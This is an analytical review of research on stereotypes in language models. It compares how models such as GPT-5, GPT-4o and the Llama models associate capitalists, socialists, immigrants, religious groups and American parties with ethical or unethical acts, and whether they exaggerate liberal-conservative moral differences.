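GPT-5 and eight other models gave communists less than their neutral share of both good and bad acts. The two shortfalls nearly cancelled out in GPT-5, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the other five models, the shortfall was much larger for bad acts. GPT-5 gave capitalists slightly more of the good acts than it gave socialists, so its negative score for capitalists comes entirely from the bad acts. The other eleven models gave capitalists less than their neutral share of good acts and more than their neutral share of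 bad ones.

Another problem is that the paper interprets these numbers as how likely a member of a group is to do wrong, when the models estimated how likely a wrongdoer is to belong to the group. Most shoplifters in Denmark may be Danes, but that doesn't make Danes especially likely to shoplift. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a liar is a capitalist depends on how many capitalists there are as well as how often they lie.

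Dividing a group's share of unethical acts by its share of neutral acts gives only a rough correction, because the shares come from verbal ratings. For GPT-5, this ratio is about 1.7 for capitalists and 0.7 for socialists. The model's answers imply that a capitalist is about two and a half times as likely as a socialist to do something unethical. For ethical acts, the corresponding ratio is 1.1 for both groups.

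For Llama 3.1 405B, the correction changes the position of communists. They get 1.6 times their neutral share of good acts and 0.75 times their neutral share of bad ones, which is at least as favourable as for socialists. Their tendency score is only half that of socialists because the model seldom assigns anyone to the communist group. The score for communists is therefore hard to interpret, and it also varied the most across models. The finding about capitalists is much more robust, since all twelve models gave them more than their neutral share of unethical acts.

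### AI sceptics, weight, schooling and residency

The scenarios were the same for the other four attributes. The table shows the lowest and highest tendency scores among the twelve models, along with GPT-5's score.

| Group | Lowest score | Highest score | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adopters | −0.14 | +0.50 | +0.16 |
| Undecided about AI | +0.01 | +0.18 | +0.11 |
| AI sceptics | −0.53 | −0.02 | −0.27 |
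| Underweight or lean | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Normal weight | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Fit or athletic | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Overweight or obese | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Diploma or lower | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.08 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Master's degree | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Doctorate or higher | +0.03 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| Citizens | 0.00 | +0.51 | 0.00 |
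| Immigrants | −0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5's most negative score in the study was for AI sceptics, lower than its score for capitalists. But the findings on sceptics are less certain than they appear, because the paper's main results and appendix conflict for two other models. For GPT-4o, the main results give +0.06 for AI adopters and −0.11 for sceptics, while the shares in the appendix imply −0.27 and +0.03. The figures for GPT-4 conflict in the same way. If the appendix is right, adopters score lower than sceptics in three of the twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which both sets of figures agree.

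The models differ most clearly on immigrants. GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored 0.00, while the four Llama models scored between −0.22 and −0.51. Llama 3.1 8B attributed 25% of neutral acts and 72% of unethical acts to immigrants. GPT-5 split every kind of act evenly between citizens and immigrants.

GPT-5 judged the same acts for weight as for residency, but its answers for weight were not evenly split. It attributed 35% of the unethical acts and 20% of the ethical ones to overweight people, though it could have answered that lying reveals nothing about a person's weight, as it did for residency. Post-training may have covered immigration more thoroughly than weight, but Bali and colleagues did not test this.

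The paper also reports a permutation test, but the shares and tendency scores are a better guide. The test checks whether a group's share of ethical or unethical acts differs from its share of neutral ones by more than chance would explain. It reshuffles the labels 10,000 times and counts how often a difference as large as the real one appears. The test doesn't measure how large a difference is. GPT-4o gave citizens 51% of ethical acts and 50% of neutral ones, and the test counts that difference as significant. The paper also reports some results inconsistently. Its summary table marks Llama 3.1 8B as biased on unethical acts for all three political groups, but its appendix lists p-values between 0.051 and 0.56, all above the 0.05 threshold.

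### Could something else explain the political result?

The result may be partly due to the word "capitalist", which can mean someone who believes in private ownership and markets or someone who owns capital and lives off it. Many people who believe in markets own very little. The prompt is about political ideology, which favours the first meaning, but a model's associations with the label presumably come from both. In much everyday writing, critics also use the word, while people who favour markets more often call themselves something else. The result therefore can't be assumed to apply to conservatives or voters on the right.

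The choice of virtues and vices also matters. The virtues in the ethical scenarios include equality, cooperation, community-mindedness and environmentalism, all of which feature in socialist writing. The vices include greed, exploitation, opportunism and wastefulness, which are standard charges against capitalism. When a model answers that someone who pays for a stranger's medicine is probably a socialist, it may be matching the act to socialism's stated aims rather than rating socialists as better people. The lists aren't wholly one-sided, since the virtues include initiative and self-belief, and the vices include conformity. But an equally long list of vices that included informing on neighbours and silencing critics might have produced different scores.

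Scenarios about honesty would be a cleaner test, because no ideology recommends lying in daily life. The published scores average over all the virtues, so they don't show whether the gap remains for honesty alone.

GPT-4o also helped write the unethical scenarios. If it already associates greed or callousness with business, it could have put traces of that association into the text, which the other models could then have picked up. The effect can't be specific to GPT-4o reading its own prose, though, because its score for capitalists (−0.33) is close to the middle of the twelve models' scores.

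GPT-4's scores on political ideology are also hard to interpret. Bali and colleagues say that it consistently answered "unknown" instead of giving a likelihood. Yet they report scores of +0.34 for socialists and −0.38 for capitalists, which are among the largest in the study, and they don't explain how they converted "unknown" into a number. They may have counted it as an even split, which would fit GPT-4's near-equal shares for neutral acts, or left those answers out. If they left them out, the scores would describe only the times GPT-4 gave a likelihood. Excluding GPT-4 would not change the range for either group, since other models have the highest and lowest scores.

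The Gemini models rated all three ideologies "low" or "very low" for every neutral act, which seems sensible, since an act such as eating lunch gives little basis for a guess. Converting the ratings to shares hides how low they all were.

None of these objections explains why all twelve models show the same association, and some, such as the overlap between virtues and socialist ideals, may be part of how it arises. But they do make it safer to say that these models, when pressed to guess, connect unkind and dishonest acts with the label "capitalist" than to say that "models think capitalists are bad people".

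### Parties and leaders

Party names are less ambiguous than ideologies. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked which was "more logically plausible". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Mistral Large and Mistral Medium. Half of the 880 prompts used fairly ordinary descriptions and half described extreme conduct. The researchers ran each prompt three times, balanced the order of the names and recorded refusals.

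These are the combined totals for the two main parties in the United States.

| Party | Positive associations | Negative associations |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 600 | 43 |
| Republicans | 48 | 580 |

Democrats received 12.5 times as many positive associations as Republicans (the paper reports 14). GPT-4o picked Democrats only for positive statements and Republicans only for negative ones. The positive rate was 93% for Biden, Obama and Kennedy, and 6% for Trump, Nixon and Bush. Some of the negative statements were serious, including one about "systemic embezzlement".

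The ratio exaggerates how strongly the models distinguish the parties. A model with only a slight preference for one sentence will still choose it every time, producing the same count as a model with a strong preference. Bali and colleagues' scale allows equal ratings, but in this test a model with no preference has to pick a name or refuse.

For the same reason, the paper's "bias rate" of 92% to 100% mostly measures how often a model answered consistently. Kumar and colleagues also treat an even split between positive and negative associations as a sign of systematic bias. But if half of the statements are positive, any model that answers all of them will produce that split, whichever party it prefers.

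The results for leaders have a different weakness, which is that they may reflect what each leader did. For example, a model may rate dishonesty as more plausible for Nixon than for Kennedy because Nixon resigned over Watergate. The party comparison is better evidence of a group association, but its plausibility ratings could also reflect what each party's politicians have done. In addition, not all of the statements concern morals. The most heavily affected themes were integrity, competence and vision, in roughly equal numbers.

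India's results don't follow a simple left-right pattern. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), on the right, received the most positive associations and also the most negative. The researchers suggest that the models treat it as both the most prominent and the most controversial party. If so, they may name it for any striking claim, good or bad. More than 70% of the associations for former BJP prime minister Vajpayee were positive, while the current prime minister, Narendra Modi, received a balanced mix of positive and negative ones. On the left, the models associated the Communist Party of India (Marxist) with torturing whistleblowers.

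Kumar and colleagues work at Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding problems. That interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but the paper's broader claims about a threat to democracy go well beyond what the counts can support.

### What models write when they don't have to choose

The two studies above make a model pick between groups. A freer approach is to have it describe one group at a time. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) had GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B list 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 groups, including liberals, conservatives, Democrats, Republicans, bankers and immigrants. The researchers then used word lists to sort the answers into 14 kinds of content, such as ability, health and morality.

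Morality was one of the most common kinds of content in the characteristics that models gave for social groups. It made up about 17% of the characteristics from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral and 25% of those from Llama 3, compared with 16% in an earlier human survey. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, how positively the model rated a group overall was also more closely related to morality than to any other kind of content.

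On a scale from −1 (all immoral) to +1 (all moral), the average across groups was +0.30 for GPT-3.5, +0.45 for Mixtral, −0.14 for Llama 3 and −0.09 for the human survey. Unlike this version of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had been post-trained as chatbots. Post-training may well have made their descriptions more favourable, though the three models also differ in size, maker and training data. If post-training raises every group's score by a similar amount, differences between groups can remain even when the descriptions are favourable overall.

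These averages don't show which political side the models described as more moral. The study did find that the models generally portrayed poor people more negatively than rich people. In Bali and colleagues' data, too, people with more education, citizens and the physically fit tend to be portrayed more favorably. Capitalists are the exception, which suggests that the word's ideological meaning, more than its connection with wealth, makes the models portray them negatively. This evidence is weak, because wealth could raise a group's scores for status and ability without making it look more honest.

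The wording also matters here because a model that lists what "most Americans" think may be reporting a stereotype accurately. Nicolas and Caliskan argue that models may not distinguish sharply between what people think and the models' own answers. They cite preliminary evidence but say this needs more research.

### Stories and religion

*StereoTales* (2026) covers the most recent models in this area, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt gave an everyday situation and one fact about the main character, such as being conservative or having a low income. Three language models then read each story and recorded 19 facts about the character, including age, job and religion.

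To find associations, the researchers calculated a ratio called lift:

lift = share of the group's stories with the trait ÷ share of all stories with the trait

The researchers kept pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 784 associations when they pooled the languages. A panel of 247 people in Britain then judged how far each one reinforces a harmful stereotype, and 118 passed the researchers' threshold for harm. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations.

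The tables that Le Jeune and colleagues published online include several about politics:

| What the prompt fixed | What the story added | Models out of 23 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Retired | 23 | 2.7 |
| Conservative | Aged 65 or over | 22 | 2.8 |
| Progressive | Single | 18 | 2.7 |
| Works in agriculture | Conservative | 17 | 6.8 |
| Progressive | Non-binary | 10 | 2.9 |
| Basic education | Conservative | 7 | 10.0 |

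None of these concerns moral conduct, and the 19 recorded facts don't include whether a character is kind or cruel. The study shows that models released in 2026 still attach unrequested traits to political labels, but it doesn't show that they still attach dishonesty to any of those labels. The largest ratios also need care, because a lift of 10 could reflect a fairly small number of stories if few characters in the whole collection have clear political views.

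Some of the most troubling associations involved religion. Twelve models made characters in business, finance or law Jewish disproportionately often, with an average lift of 8.8, and ten did the same for characters with high incomes. Twelve gave Christian characters a basic education unusually often. In all ten languages, Muslim characters were more likely than others to be immigrants, but this link was weaker (a lift of 1.6) and met the criteria only in the analysis by language.

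Models produced more harmful associations about Christians in the seven languages for which the researchers treated Christians as part of the majority than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. This reverses the general pattern, in which a language's minorities fared worse. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English, for instance, stories about Christians often feature working-class Latin American immigrants, and that the stereotypes are about those immigrants. If so, the associations reflect class and origin rather than religion. Similarly, models may associate conservatives with retirement only because they associate them with old age.

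Models also rated the associations, and their ratings correlated moderately with the panel's (0.62). On average, they rated stereotypes about political orientation, religion, education and immigration as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. This fits the idea that developers have trained models to detect some kinds of stereotype more than others. It fits less well with GPT-5's even treatment of immigrants in Bali and colleagues' test, since immigration is one of the topics on which models gave lower harm ratings than people did.

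*From Myth to Model* (Gutman and Gilead, 2026), a study of Jewish names, comes somewhat closer to moral character. According to *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026), ChatGPT listed 126 typically Jewish names, such as Ethan Katz, and 126 non-Jewish ones, such as Tyler Johnson, then wrote a 100-word biography for each. The researchers deleted the names and all references to religion, then had a different model rate the characters. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and Mistral.

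The characters originally given Jewish names came across as more competent, privileged, dominant and self-controlled, but less likeable and less concerned with the group. When the researchers asked which fictional characters fitted this profile, the models chose figures such as Michael Corleone and Hannibal Lecter. For the other profile, they chose Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson.

Since the second model never saw the names, its ratings must come from something in the biographies. The first model may have written the characters as cold, or the second may have reacted to their jobs and homes. A model may rate a New York lawyer as more dominant and less likeable than a small-town teacher, whatever their names. The non-Jewish names may also suggest a particular class or region, and a wider range of comparison names would help to separate these explanations. The result shows a link between Jewish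 names and a capable but cold type of person, but not that models expect Jews to behave unethically, although this type is uncomfortably similar to the scheming villain.

### Nationality and culture

Research on nationality has mostly examined which moral priorities models attribute to people from different countries. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how an average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, then compared the estimates with real answers. The questionnaire uses a newer version of moral foundations theory, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewards should match merit).

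*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that compared answers from 90,802 people with 103,680 estimates from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated concern for care and authority in the West, and underestimated concern for equality and purity almost everywhere.

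To summarise the error for a country, the researchers treated its six average scores as a point in six-dimensional space and measured how far the model's point was from the real one:

distance = √[Σ (model's estimate − survey average)²]

The distance was greatest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, but it doesn't show whether a model's scores are too high or too low. Scores that are half a point too high on all six values give a distance of 1.22, as do scores that are half a point too low. The claim that models underrate non-Western people therefore depends on the scores for individual values.

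A difference in priorities doesn't make one country more moral than another. But an estimate that is too low overall resembles a judgement of character, because it implies that people there care less about right and wrong.

Some of the gap may come from the human answers. People in some countries may be more inclined to agree with any questionnaire statement, which would raise those countries' scores on every value. The respondents also took part online, so they may be better educated and more internationally connected than others in their countries. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that wouldn't remove either problem.

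Two follow-up tests make it less likely that the errors come from a fault in the questionnaire or its language. The models still underestimated non-Western values when the researchers asked the questions in local languages and compared the estimates with new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries. A separate questionnaire, based on a theory of morality as cooperation and covering 63 countries, also showed large errors for non-Western populations. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models match the moral attitudes of rich Western countries better than those of other regions. In that study, newer models trained to follow instructions matched human answers much better than older or smaller models, many of which showed no correlation with those answers or a negative one.

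### Putting the results side by side

The studies have no common unit, so their numbers can't show which group fares worst.

| Study | What the main number means | Does it measure conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues | Share of ethical acts minus share of unethical acts | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | How often a model prefers one party for a statement | Partly |
| Nicolas and Caliskan | Balance of moral and immoral words | Yes, but averaged over all groups |
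| Le Jeune and colleagues | How many times more often than usual a trait appears | No |
| Gutman and Gilead | Ratings of characters in anonymous biographies | Only indirectly |
| Zewail and colleagues | Gap between a model's estimate and a survey | No, it measures priorities |

In both the American party comparison and Bali and colleagues' comparison of ideologies, the label further to the left did better, with communists as a partial exception. But the two results don't measure the same association, because the Democratic Party isn't socialist and both American parties support private enterprise. The left had no such advantage in India.

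Le Jeune and colleagues found that models disproportionately give finance jobs and high incomes to Jewish characters. Likewise, Gutman and Gilead found that biographies written for Jewish names suggest privilege and competence. A similar stereotype of people as capable but cold may explain GPT-5's answers about capitalists.

All the models Bali and colleagues tested linked little schooling with unethical acts, and seven of the models in the story study linked it with being conservative. A model that makes both associations might portray conservatives as less ethical even if it doesn't directly associate conservatism with bad conduct. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and only one model, GPT-4o, appears in both studies.

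GPT-4o is also the only model that appears in both political tests. It scored −0.33 for capitalists and never chose Republicans for a positive statement, but it scored 0.00 for immigrants. It evidently didn't have similarly strong associations for every group that people commonly stereotype.

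## Do models exaggerate the moral differences between left and right?

The models tested so far are mostly right about the direction of the moral differences between liberals and conservatives, but they often overstate the size of those differences, especially on loyalty, authority and purity. People also exaggerate these differences, so a model's answers need comparing with human guesses as well as with the real figures.

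### How far people exaggerate

In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) studied 2,212 American volunteers (1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives). One half of their questionnaire asks how relevant various concerns are to deciding right and wrong, and the other asks how far the person agrees with moral statements. Each half had three versions, to be answered as oneself, as "a typical liberal" or as "a typical conservative". Each volunteer completed four of the six versions, chosen at random.

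The table averages the two halves. Scores are on a six-point scale, and a higher score means more concern.

| Foundation | Liberals' own answers | Answers as a typical liberal | Conservatives' own answers | Answers as a typical conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Fairness | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Loyalty | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Authority | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
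| Purity | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The volunteers got the direction of the difference right on all five foundations. But on average they thought the typical liberal and the typical conservative were 1.41 points apart, when the real gap was 0.57. Even the most liberal and most conservative volunteers were only 0.98 points apart.

Most of the error was about conservatives. People's picture of the typical liberal was close to the real average, but they underestimated the typical conservative's concern for harm and fairness and overestimated their concern for loyalty, authority and purity. The underestimate is the more hostile part of the stereotype, since it comes close to calling conservatives callous.

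Liberals exaggerated most. The real gap on the relevance of harm was 0.57 points, which liberals estimated at 1.78 and conservatives at 0.58. But on the relevance of authority, the real gap was 0.43 and both groups guessed about 1.1. Both groups also exaggerated the views of their own side.

Liberals, the least accurate group, made up over half of the volunteers, so their guesses carry extra weight in the averages. Some people may also have taken "typical" to mean a textbook example rather than an average member. But the exaggeration remained when Graham and colleagues compared the guesses with a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people.

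### The exaggeration factor

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers asked each model for the position of Republicans and of Democrats, 20 times per question, and compared the averages with real people's answers. This tests how a model describes a group, since it doesn't have to play a Republican or give its own view.

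For real answers on moral foundations, the researchers used an existing dataset of 919 people, keeping the 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. For policy, they used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, on topics such as defence spending, health insurance and abortion. All but one of the policy questions have a seven-point scale.

To measure exaggeration, they took a formula from research on human stereotypes:

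predicted mean = (1 + γ) × group's real mean − γ × other group's real mean

If Republicans actually average 4.0 on a question and Democrats average 3.0, a gamma of 0.6 gives a prediction for Republicans of 1.6 × 4.0 − 0.6 × 3.0, or 4.6. That is too high by 60% of the real one-point gap. A gamma of zero would give the correct 4.0, and a gamma of −0.33 would give 3.67, which makes Republicans look more like Democrats than they are. If gamma is also 0.6 for Democrats, the model predicts 2.4 for them, and the gap grows from 1.0 to 2.2.

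The table gives the average gamma for each model, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Who made the prediction | Moral foundations | Election questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.90 (0.51) | 0.76 (1.75) |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 (1.13) | 0.89 (0.71) |
| Gemini Pro | 0.45 (0.67) | 1.66 (1.03) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 (0.50) | 1.66 (0.86) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.02 (0.54) | 0.86 (1.74) |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.33 (2.18) | 0.59 (2.19) |
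| Human respondents | no data | 0.44 (1.16) |

The standard deviations are large because gamma varies so much between questions and between foundations, while the models' answers were fairly stable across the 20 runs. GPT-4's average of 0.60 on moral foundations combines positive values for loyalty (2.14), authority (1.25) and purity (0.48) with negative values for care (−0.44) and fairness (−0.49). GPT-4 thus made Republicans far more loyal and deferential than they are but brought them closer to Democrats on care and fairness, and the average doesn't reflect either result.

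Gamma is also unstable when the real gap is small, because it measures the error as a multiple of that gap. On women's role in society, Republican respondents averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. People placed the Republican Party at 3.74, an error of less than one point on a seven-point scale, but this gives a gamma of 3.26. Excluding this question lowers the human average from 0.44 to 0.13 and raises GPT-4's to about 1.0, so the finding that models exaggerated more than people on the election questions doesn't depend on that question.

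Another gap in the published gammas is that they cover only the Republican side. In a separate check of the election questions, GPT-4 placed Republicans about half a point too far right and Democrats about a point and a half too far left. Its error was larger for Democrats, the reverse of what Graham and colleagues found for people.

### Is the human comparison fair?

On the election questions, voters gave their own positions, while the models gave the party's. A party's politicians can hold more extreme positions than its voters, so a model could describe the party accurately and still get a high gamma. On women's role, for example, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B both put the Democratic Party at exactly 1, which stands for full equality with men. Democratic voters averaged 2.56, but 1 seems a fair description of the party's current stance.

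The survey also goes back decades, and Jeoung and colleagues pooled answers from many years. Respondents judged the parties as they were at the time, whereas the models probably described something closer to the parties of the 2020s. If the parties have moved apart, some of the models' apparent exaggeration comes from more recent information.

The moral foundations results avoid the first problem, but they include no human guesses. The 2012 study provides a rough substitute. Applying the same formula to its averages for conservatives gives a human gamma of about 1.0 across the five foundations, higher than for any of the six models. Small differences mean little, because the studies used different samples and the 2012 study asked about conservatives rather than Republicans. Still, nothing here suggests that the models exaggerated the right's moral priorities more than people do.

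People underestimated conservatives' concern for care and fairness by about as much as the real gap between left and right. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did for fairness, with a gamma of 1.13 each.

### Why a true difference gets stretched

Jeoung and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to representativeness, the tendency to judge a group by what sets it apart rather than by what is common within it. People associate the Irish with red hair, for instance, even though only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, because less than 2% of people worldwide do.

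If this explains the models' errors, the errors should be larger when a group's most distinctive answer is not its most common one. Jeoung and colleagues give one example of each case. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most distinctive and the most common Republican answer, and the largest error among four models was 0.89 points. On defence spending, the most distinctive Republican answer was 6 but the most common was 4, and the largest error among the four was 2.01 points. This fits the theory, but two questions are too few to establish it.

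They also compared Llama 2 70B with its base version, which had no post-training on human feedback. The two versions gave the same placement in 40% of cases. The base version exaggerated less about Republicans in 25% of cases and less about Democrats in 5%. Post-training may therefore have added to the stereotype, but with ten questions and two parties, 25% is only five answers. Adding a warning about stereotypes to the prompt reduced a related measure of exaggeration in most of the models.

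### Answering as a liberal or a conservative

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, had models fill in the moral foundations questionnaire themselves. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an open model with few safeguards. The researchers used three kinds of prompt:

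- The default prompt had only instructions for answering.
- The ideological prompt asked for answers from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme".
- The persona prompt added a short biography. There were 14 for each side, based on survey data about which Americans tend to be liberal or conservative. One conservative is a 61-year-old Protestant with a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa, and one liberal is an atheist urban planner in Seattle.

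Only the default prompt shows a model's own political leaning. The other two prompts assign the models a role, so the responses show how the models portray each side.

With the default prompt, the models scored higher than both human groups on all five foundations, by 0.2 to 1.7 points compared with liberals and 0.5 to 1.0 points compared with conservatives. These default answers resembled those the same models gave when answering as conservatives, and differed significantly from them only on fairness.

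The human answers came from the same 2,212 volunteers as in the 2012 study, so the two studies' results can be compared. The table shows the conservative average minus the liberal average, calculated from the figures in both papers.

| Foundation | Real gap | Gap that people believed in | Models given an ideology | Models given a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.56 | −1.16 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
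| Fairness | −0.69 | −1.41 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | +0.30 | +0.87 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.05 | +1.72 | +1.50 | +2.57 |

When given only an ideology, the models exaggerated the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity about as much as people did. On care and fairness, people estimated the gap at twice its real size, while the models' answers showed almost no gap. The models were also much more accurate when answering as liberals than as conservatives. Their liberal answers were within 0.3 points of real liberals' answers on every foundation, while their conservative answers were 0.4 to 0.8 points too high.

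The biographies made the portrayal much more extreme. Conservative personas scored 1.38 points above real conservatives on both purity and authority, whereas people who answered as a typical conservative overshot by only about half a point on each.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues emphasise the standardised differences, which were 2.30 for purity and 2.64 for authority. These are very large by the standards of psychology, but they partly reflect how uniform the models' answers were. A standardised difference divides the gap by the spread of the scores, so it grows when a model gives every conservative persona nearly the same answer. On loyalty, the personas were off by 1.13 points, not much less than on authority, but the standardised difference was only 0.89 because those answers varied more. Uniformity is itself a form of stereotyping, since real conservatives disagree with one another. *Tracing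 Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* summarises earlier research that also found too little variation in models' moral answers.

The paper pools results from all four models, so it can't show whether one of them caused most of the effect. The models were also small or inexpensive for their time, and none used extended reasoning.

### Agreement, old data and a mismatched scale

A tendency to agree could explain much of this. Agreeing with a statement on the moral foundations questionnaire always raises the score, so a model that agrees with everything will score high on all five foundations, as the models do by default. This tendency would also explain why the default answers resemble the models' conservative answers, even if the models have no conservative lean. Real conservatives spread their concern more evenly over the five foundations than liberals do, and a respondent who agrees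 with everything has a similarly even profile. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues raise this possibility and say it needs further experiments.

GPT-4's results in the Jeoung study are consistent with this explanation. The model overstated how much Republicans agree with statements about care and fairness as well as loyalty and authority. A preference for high numbers can't be the reason, because Jeoung and colleagues reversed the scale for care and fairness. Another possibility is that post-training discourages models from describing any large group as uncaring. Opposing statements, such as "Soldiers should refuse orders they disagree with", would help distinguish the two, since only a model with a fixed image of conservatives would reject them.

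However, agreement can't explain the whole result. The same models gave much lower scores on loyalty, authority and purity when answering as liberals, so they do distinguish between the two sides.

A smaller worry is that the prompt in the Smith-Vaniz study sets a scale of 0 to 5, but the paper describes scores from 1 to 6. If the researchers had converted only one set of answers, every model score would be off by a full point in the same direction. This is unlikely, because the models' liberal answers are within 0.3 points of the human averages on all five foundations. A one-point shift would have had to cancel out a real error of about the same size each time.

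A harder problem is that the models and the humans may have answered different questions. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe giving the models only statements to agree or disagree with, but the gaps in their human data match the 2012 averages over both halves of the questionnaire, including the relevance ratings. On the statements alone, the human gap between liberals and conservatives is larger, at 1.20 for authority and 1.41 for purity. By that measure, models given only an ideology exaggerated the gaps slightly (1.55 and 1.50), while models given detailed personas still exaggerated them a great deal.

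The human data are also old. Liberals and conservatives may have moved further apart since 2009, which would make the models' wider gaps partly right. The volunteers had a median age of 28 and match some of the personas poorly. A 61-year-old Protestant shopkeeper may well care more about purity than a conservative in his twenties who takes psychology tests online. Even so, the most conservative volunteers scored only about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the average conservative on purity and authority, far less than the 1.38 points that the personas added.

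### A real difference or a caricature?

Several findings suggest that models have learned something real about how the two sides think. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight open models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then examined how the models' internal activations related concepts such as soft and hard, or collective and individual. They also trained simple word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two personas correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between the two sets of texts, which would not happen if the personas were random or invented stereotypes.

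But a correlation does not measure the size of the differences between the two sides. It would stay the same if a model doubled every difference. Campaign emails and partisan podcasts are also unlikely to represent ordinary voters, so a model could learn perfectly how committed partisans write and still give a distorted picture of the people who vote for their side.

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the expected split in a more practical setting. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B were given 131 real disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged the disputes while playing characters drawn from a set of 500 that varied in age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality. Right-wing characters put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and left-wing ones on care and fairness.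 Ideology and personality affected the judgements more than age or class did.

This supports the direction of the association but not its accuracy, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the size of the split with human data. The ideology labels also partly implied the result. The four labels were libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left and authoritarian right, and a character described as authoritarian would be expected to care about authority.

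The evidence for caricature is strongest when a prompt includes a lot of detail. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that, for larger models, longer character descriptions usually moved answers to a political test further from the model's default. This is likely because a model treats each detail as separate evidence of the character's politics. Being Protestant, rural and short of money each makes a person somewhat more likely to be conservative, but these traits overlap, so a model that counts them separately will portray someone more conservative than almost any real person with all three. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, but a simple test would be to remove one detail at a time from the biographies.

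A model's exaggerated portrayal of a political group can still be more accurate than people's beliefs about that group. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that a bot representing Republicans was 0.61 standard deviations more extreme on environmental attitudes than real Republicans, while Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations.

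The idea that models simply copied the human stereotype from their training text fits the results on loyalty, authority and purity well, but fits those on care and fairness poorly. People's errors about conservatives are at least as large on care and fairness, yet most of the models tested here did not repeat them consistently. The models seem to have learned the milder part of the stereotype, that conservatives are unusually devoted to order and tradition, more reliably than the part that makes them sound heartless.

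All these comparisons of moral foundations use questionnaires about principles, so they don't show how much models would exaggerate the smaller differences that Blumenau and Lauderdale found when people judged concrete violations.

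## Do the associations survive from one model version to the next?

In Bali and colleagues' data, the link between capitalists and unethical behaviour persisted through every change of version and weakened markedly only between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Links involving other groups shrank, grew or disappeared, and the same update sometimes weakened one link while strengthening another.

### What counts as persisting

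An association can persist in three senses:

- The direction persists if the new version still links the same group with worse (or better) conduct.
- The ranking persists if the groups stay in the same order.
- The size persists if the gap between the groups is about as large as before.

An association can keep its direction from one version to the next while its size and the ranking of the groups change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capitalists score −0.40, communists +0.10 and socialists +0.30 in an old version, and −0.10, +0.06 and +0.04 in its successor. Capitalists still have a negative score, and it is still the lowest of the three. But communists now rank above socialists, and the score for capitalists has shrunk by three-quarters.

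Some tests can't detect all three. For example, Kumar and colleagues had models choose between Democrats and Republicans, so their test wouldn't reveal a weaker preference in a later model that still chose Democrats every time.

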